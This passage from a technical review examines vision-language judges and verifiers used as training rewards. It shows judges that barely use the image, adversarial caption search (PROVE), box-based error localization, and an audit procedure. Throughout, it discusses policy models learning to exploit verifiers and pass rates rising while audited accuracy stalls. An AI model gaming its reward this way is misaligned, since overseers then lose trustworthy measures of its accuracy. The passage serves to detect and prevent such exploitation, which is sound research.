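The 3B model's improvement disappears when recalculated. The 7B model's improvement comes entirely from MathVerse, where the rate is 4.7% with the self-reward and 15.5% without it. On the other seven benchmarks, the rate averages 7.1% with the self-reward and 6.7% without it.

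The RealWorldQA and HallusionBench scores range from 0.07 to 0.10 and are probably fractions, meaning 7 to 10%. With that correction, the 7B model's averages without MathVerse are 9.1 in both cases. These results therefore don't show that the self-reward generally reduces shortcuts, and the MathVerse result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

### Judges that have the image but barely use it

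The prompt partly determines whether a verifier uses the image it receives. In *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026), the first version of a verifier was given a video frame and a claim, and was asked "Does the image support this claim?" It accepted all 40 claims in the test set, including deliberately false ones. It even confirmed that a car was blue when the frame came from an animated short with no car. Its stated reasons mostly repeated the claims. Because it accepted everything, its Youden's index was zero, and as a reward it would have given a policy model no information about which claims were true.

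Broader tests suggest that this is an extreme case of a common weakness. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models could choose the better of two answers to a question about an image, with and without the image. On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with human preferences 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. Across the six models, the image added at most 3 points on that benchmark and 5 on a second one.

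The judges relied heavily on how informative an answer seemed. In one example, the question was about the name of a park, which the image doesn't show. One answer acknowledged this, while the other gave an invented name, supposedly inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model, when asked directly, answered that the name could not be determined. Zou and colleagues measured this preference by comparing the judges' accuracy when the more informative answer was right with their accuracy when it was wrong. For GPT-4o the gap was 59 points, and still about 45 points after they made the answers equal in length.

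The benchmark partly hid the problem because the more informative answer was wrong in only 32% of its pairs. When Zou and colleagues raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell from over 65% to about 55%, close to random guessing. Reinforcement learning could cause a similar shift by producing more descriptions that are detailed but false.

These results come from comparisons between whole answers, so they don't transfer directly to a judge that checks one claim at a time. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, are also well behind the best models of late 2026. But several of the published training runs used judges of that generation, including PeRL-VL, which used GPT-4o.

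Better instructions can recover some of the lost ability. Zou and colleagues had the judge first correct each answer against the image, then compare the original answers with the corrected version. This raised accuracy by up to 9.8 points without further training. *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark of judges for systems that assist visually impaired people, also improved its judges by making them extract visual evidence before deciding. Without that step, the judges were poor at identifying exactly what was wrong with a response. *VIABLE* warns against using them as rewards without testing them first.

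### Searching for captions that fool the verifier

Instead of waiting for a policy model to find a verifier's weaknesses, a team can search for them in advance. Huang, Du and Snoek (2026), in *Perturb, Repair, Verify*, do this with a method called PROVE. One small model plays three roles, each with its own prompt:

1. The Mutator takes a correct caption and changes one object, attribute, count or relation. For example, it turns "four divers" into "five divers".
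2. The Verifier compares the altered caption with the image and explains any mismatch.
3. The Repairer uses the explanation to correct the caption.
4. The Verifier judges the repaired caption.

The Mutator's reward is

$$r_M = \mathbb{1}[\text{altered caption accepted}] + 0.5\,\mathbb{1}[\text{repaired caption rejected}] - 0.3\,C$$

where $C$ is a cost that grows with the length of the text it replaces. It therefore earns most from a small change that the Verifier misses. The Repairer earns its reward mainly when the Verifier accepts the correction. The Verifier has no reward of its own, but it changes during training because all three roles share the same weights.

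Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B this way on 48,000 images with captions, then audited it with labels that played no part in training:

| Audit measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accuracy on a fixed set | 75.8% | 83.6% |
| Altered captions with a real, local error | 82.4% | 92.1% |
| Correct and minimal repairs | 55.2% | 73.4% |
| All steps of an episode correct | 40.8% | 64.2% |

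The second row matters because the Mutator also earns a reward when its change leaves the caption true, since the Verifier then correctly accepts the caption. Before training, more than a sixth of the changes did not introduce a valid error.

PROVE raised the average score on four benchmarks of fine image-text matching from 83.2 to 86.9. A fixed set of altered captions, which the researchers generated once, raised it to 85.0, about half of PROVE's gain, and took 48 GPU-hours instead of 88. When Huang and colleagues left one type of change out of training, the model kept about half of its gain on that type.

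Over three training runs that repaired these weaknesses, the model's average score on ViVerBench, a wider test of visual verification that includes mazes, charts and user interfaces, fell from 55.2 to 53.1. Small or hidden objects, crowded scenes and overlapping items also remained difficult.

The study shows why the Verifier's own pass rate can't replace an audit. During training, the pass rate rose 27.3 points, from 36.0% to 63.3%, while audited accuracy rose only 7.8 points. Between steps 450 and 600, the pass rate rose ten points while the average on three broader benchmarks fell slightly. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier trained this way can learn to accept wrong captions. They did not use the Verifier to reward a separate policy model, so we don't know how reliable it would be if another model were trained against it.

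### Making the verifier show where the error is

A verifier that must explain its verdict can still give an empty reason, as the one that confirmed the blue car did. A location in the image is easier to check. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-M1*, the verifier decides whether an image matches a prompt and, if not, draws a box around the mismatch. A rule compares this box with a known correct one by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover:

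$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area of union}}$$

The score is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. A verifier that correctly rejects an image by guessing is unlikely to mark the right place, so the box helps detect lucky guesses that can't be identified from the yes-or-no verdict alone.

Zhang and colleagues compared boxes with written explanations, which a separate language model checked against a reference. Training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's ViVerBench score from 0.654 to 0.671 with boxes and 0.670 with explanations. The two methods are effectively tied on accuracy, although the paper says that boxes outperform text. Boxes were faster to score, at 0.021 milliseconds against 20.2 for an explanation, and they involved no second model that could be exploited.

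Training the verdict and the box as separate tasks raised the score further, to 0.680. When a single reward combined them, the model could earn credit for a box only after a correct rejection, so it got little training signal for locating errors while its verdicts were still poor. With separate training, the counting score rose from 0.489 to 0.565, but the maze score fell from 0.420 to 0.380. The best version was still wrong on about a third of the benchmark.

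Boxes are also a poor fit for some false descriptions. If a caption mentions a cat that isn't there, no part of the image contains the error. An object detector, a model trained to locate objects, can cover that case. In *VL-GENRM*, Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2025) use a detector to look for each object that a response mentions, and they label the response a hallucination if the detector can't find one. They train a verifier on these labels because a verifier that learns only from its own judgments tends to reinforce its biases. But a detector provides little information about relations or values, and it can miss small objects that are present.

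### An audit procedure

The following steps combine the most useful parts of these studies.

1. **Label a sample of the policy model's own descriptions.** One group of people should see the image and mark false statements. A second group should try to answer the question from the description, without the image or the correct answer. Comparing both sets of labels with the verifier's verdicts gives separate accept rates for truth and sufficiency. The number of bad descriptions matters most for measuring false accepts. With MoCA's 339, the 95% margin of error around 13% is about 3.6 points, and with 100 it would be 6.6.

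Running the verifier several times on each description can also reveal noise in its verdicts, though not systematic errors. In a separate test of answer checking, Wang and colleagues ran each model-based check five times on 273 answers. A plain prompt gave the same verdict every time for 78.6% of the answers, and their fixed procedure did so for 92.3%. Simple matching rules were perfectly consistent but only 67.0% accurate.

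2. **Use an auditor unrelated to the training judge.** PeRL-VL used GPT-4o for both jobs, which leaves any blind spot of that model undetected. A different model helps only if its errors are different. *Breaking Déjà Vu* (2026) tested vision-language models as auditors of systems that recognize places from photographs. Of the false matches that these models accepted, 99% had also fooled conventional methods. The auditors still improved verification by rejecting other false matches, but agreement between two automatic checks is weak evidence on the hardest cases. People should therefore label some of the descriptions that both accept.

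3. **Alter the claims and the images.** *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) provides a useful list of errors to plant: substituted objects, changed attributes, swapped spatial relations, invented details and important omissions. Reporting the accept rate for each type shows which errors a policy model could exploit. The images can be altered in the same way. *To See or To Please* (2026) replaces each one with a black image, random noise or an unrelated picture. A judge that accepts as many specific descriptions under these conditions is not using the image. For a text-only reader, the equivalent is to remove the description or swap in one from another image.

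EPVPV-PRM's corruption test applies the same idea to recorded facts. But planted errors are usually easier to notice than natural ones, so this step can't replace the labeled sample.

4. **Repeat the measurements during training.** Each check needs a fixed set of descriptions and a fresh sample from the current policy model. The fixed set shows whether the verifier has changed, which matters when it shares weights with the policy. If the verifier is frozen, its results on the fixed set will stay much the same, and only the fresh sample can show that the policy has learned to exploit it. A rising pass rate together with a rising false accept rate on fresh samples is a reason to stop and repair the verifier.

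5. **Test for hallucination outside the reward.** The benchmark should use images, questions and a scoring method that played no part in training. It should also depend on the image. Lan and Walter (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, found that removing a large share of the image data that reaches the model barely lowered scores on a widely used hallucination benchmark. Running the chosen benchmark once with degraded images shows whether it can detect a change in perception. If the score hardly falls, a gain on it after training says little about whether the model's descriptions have become more accurate.
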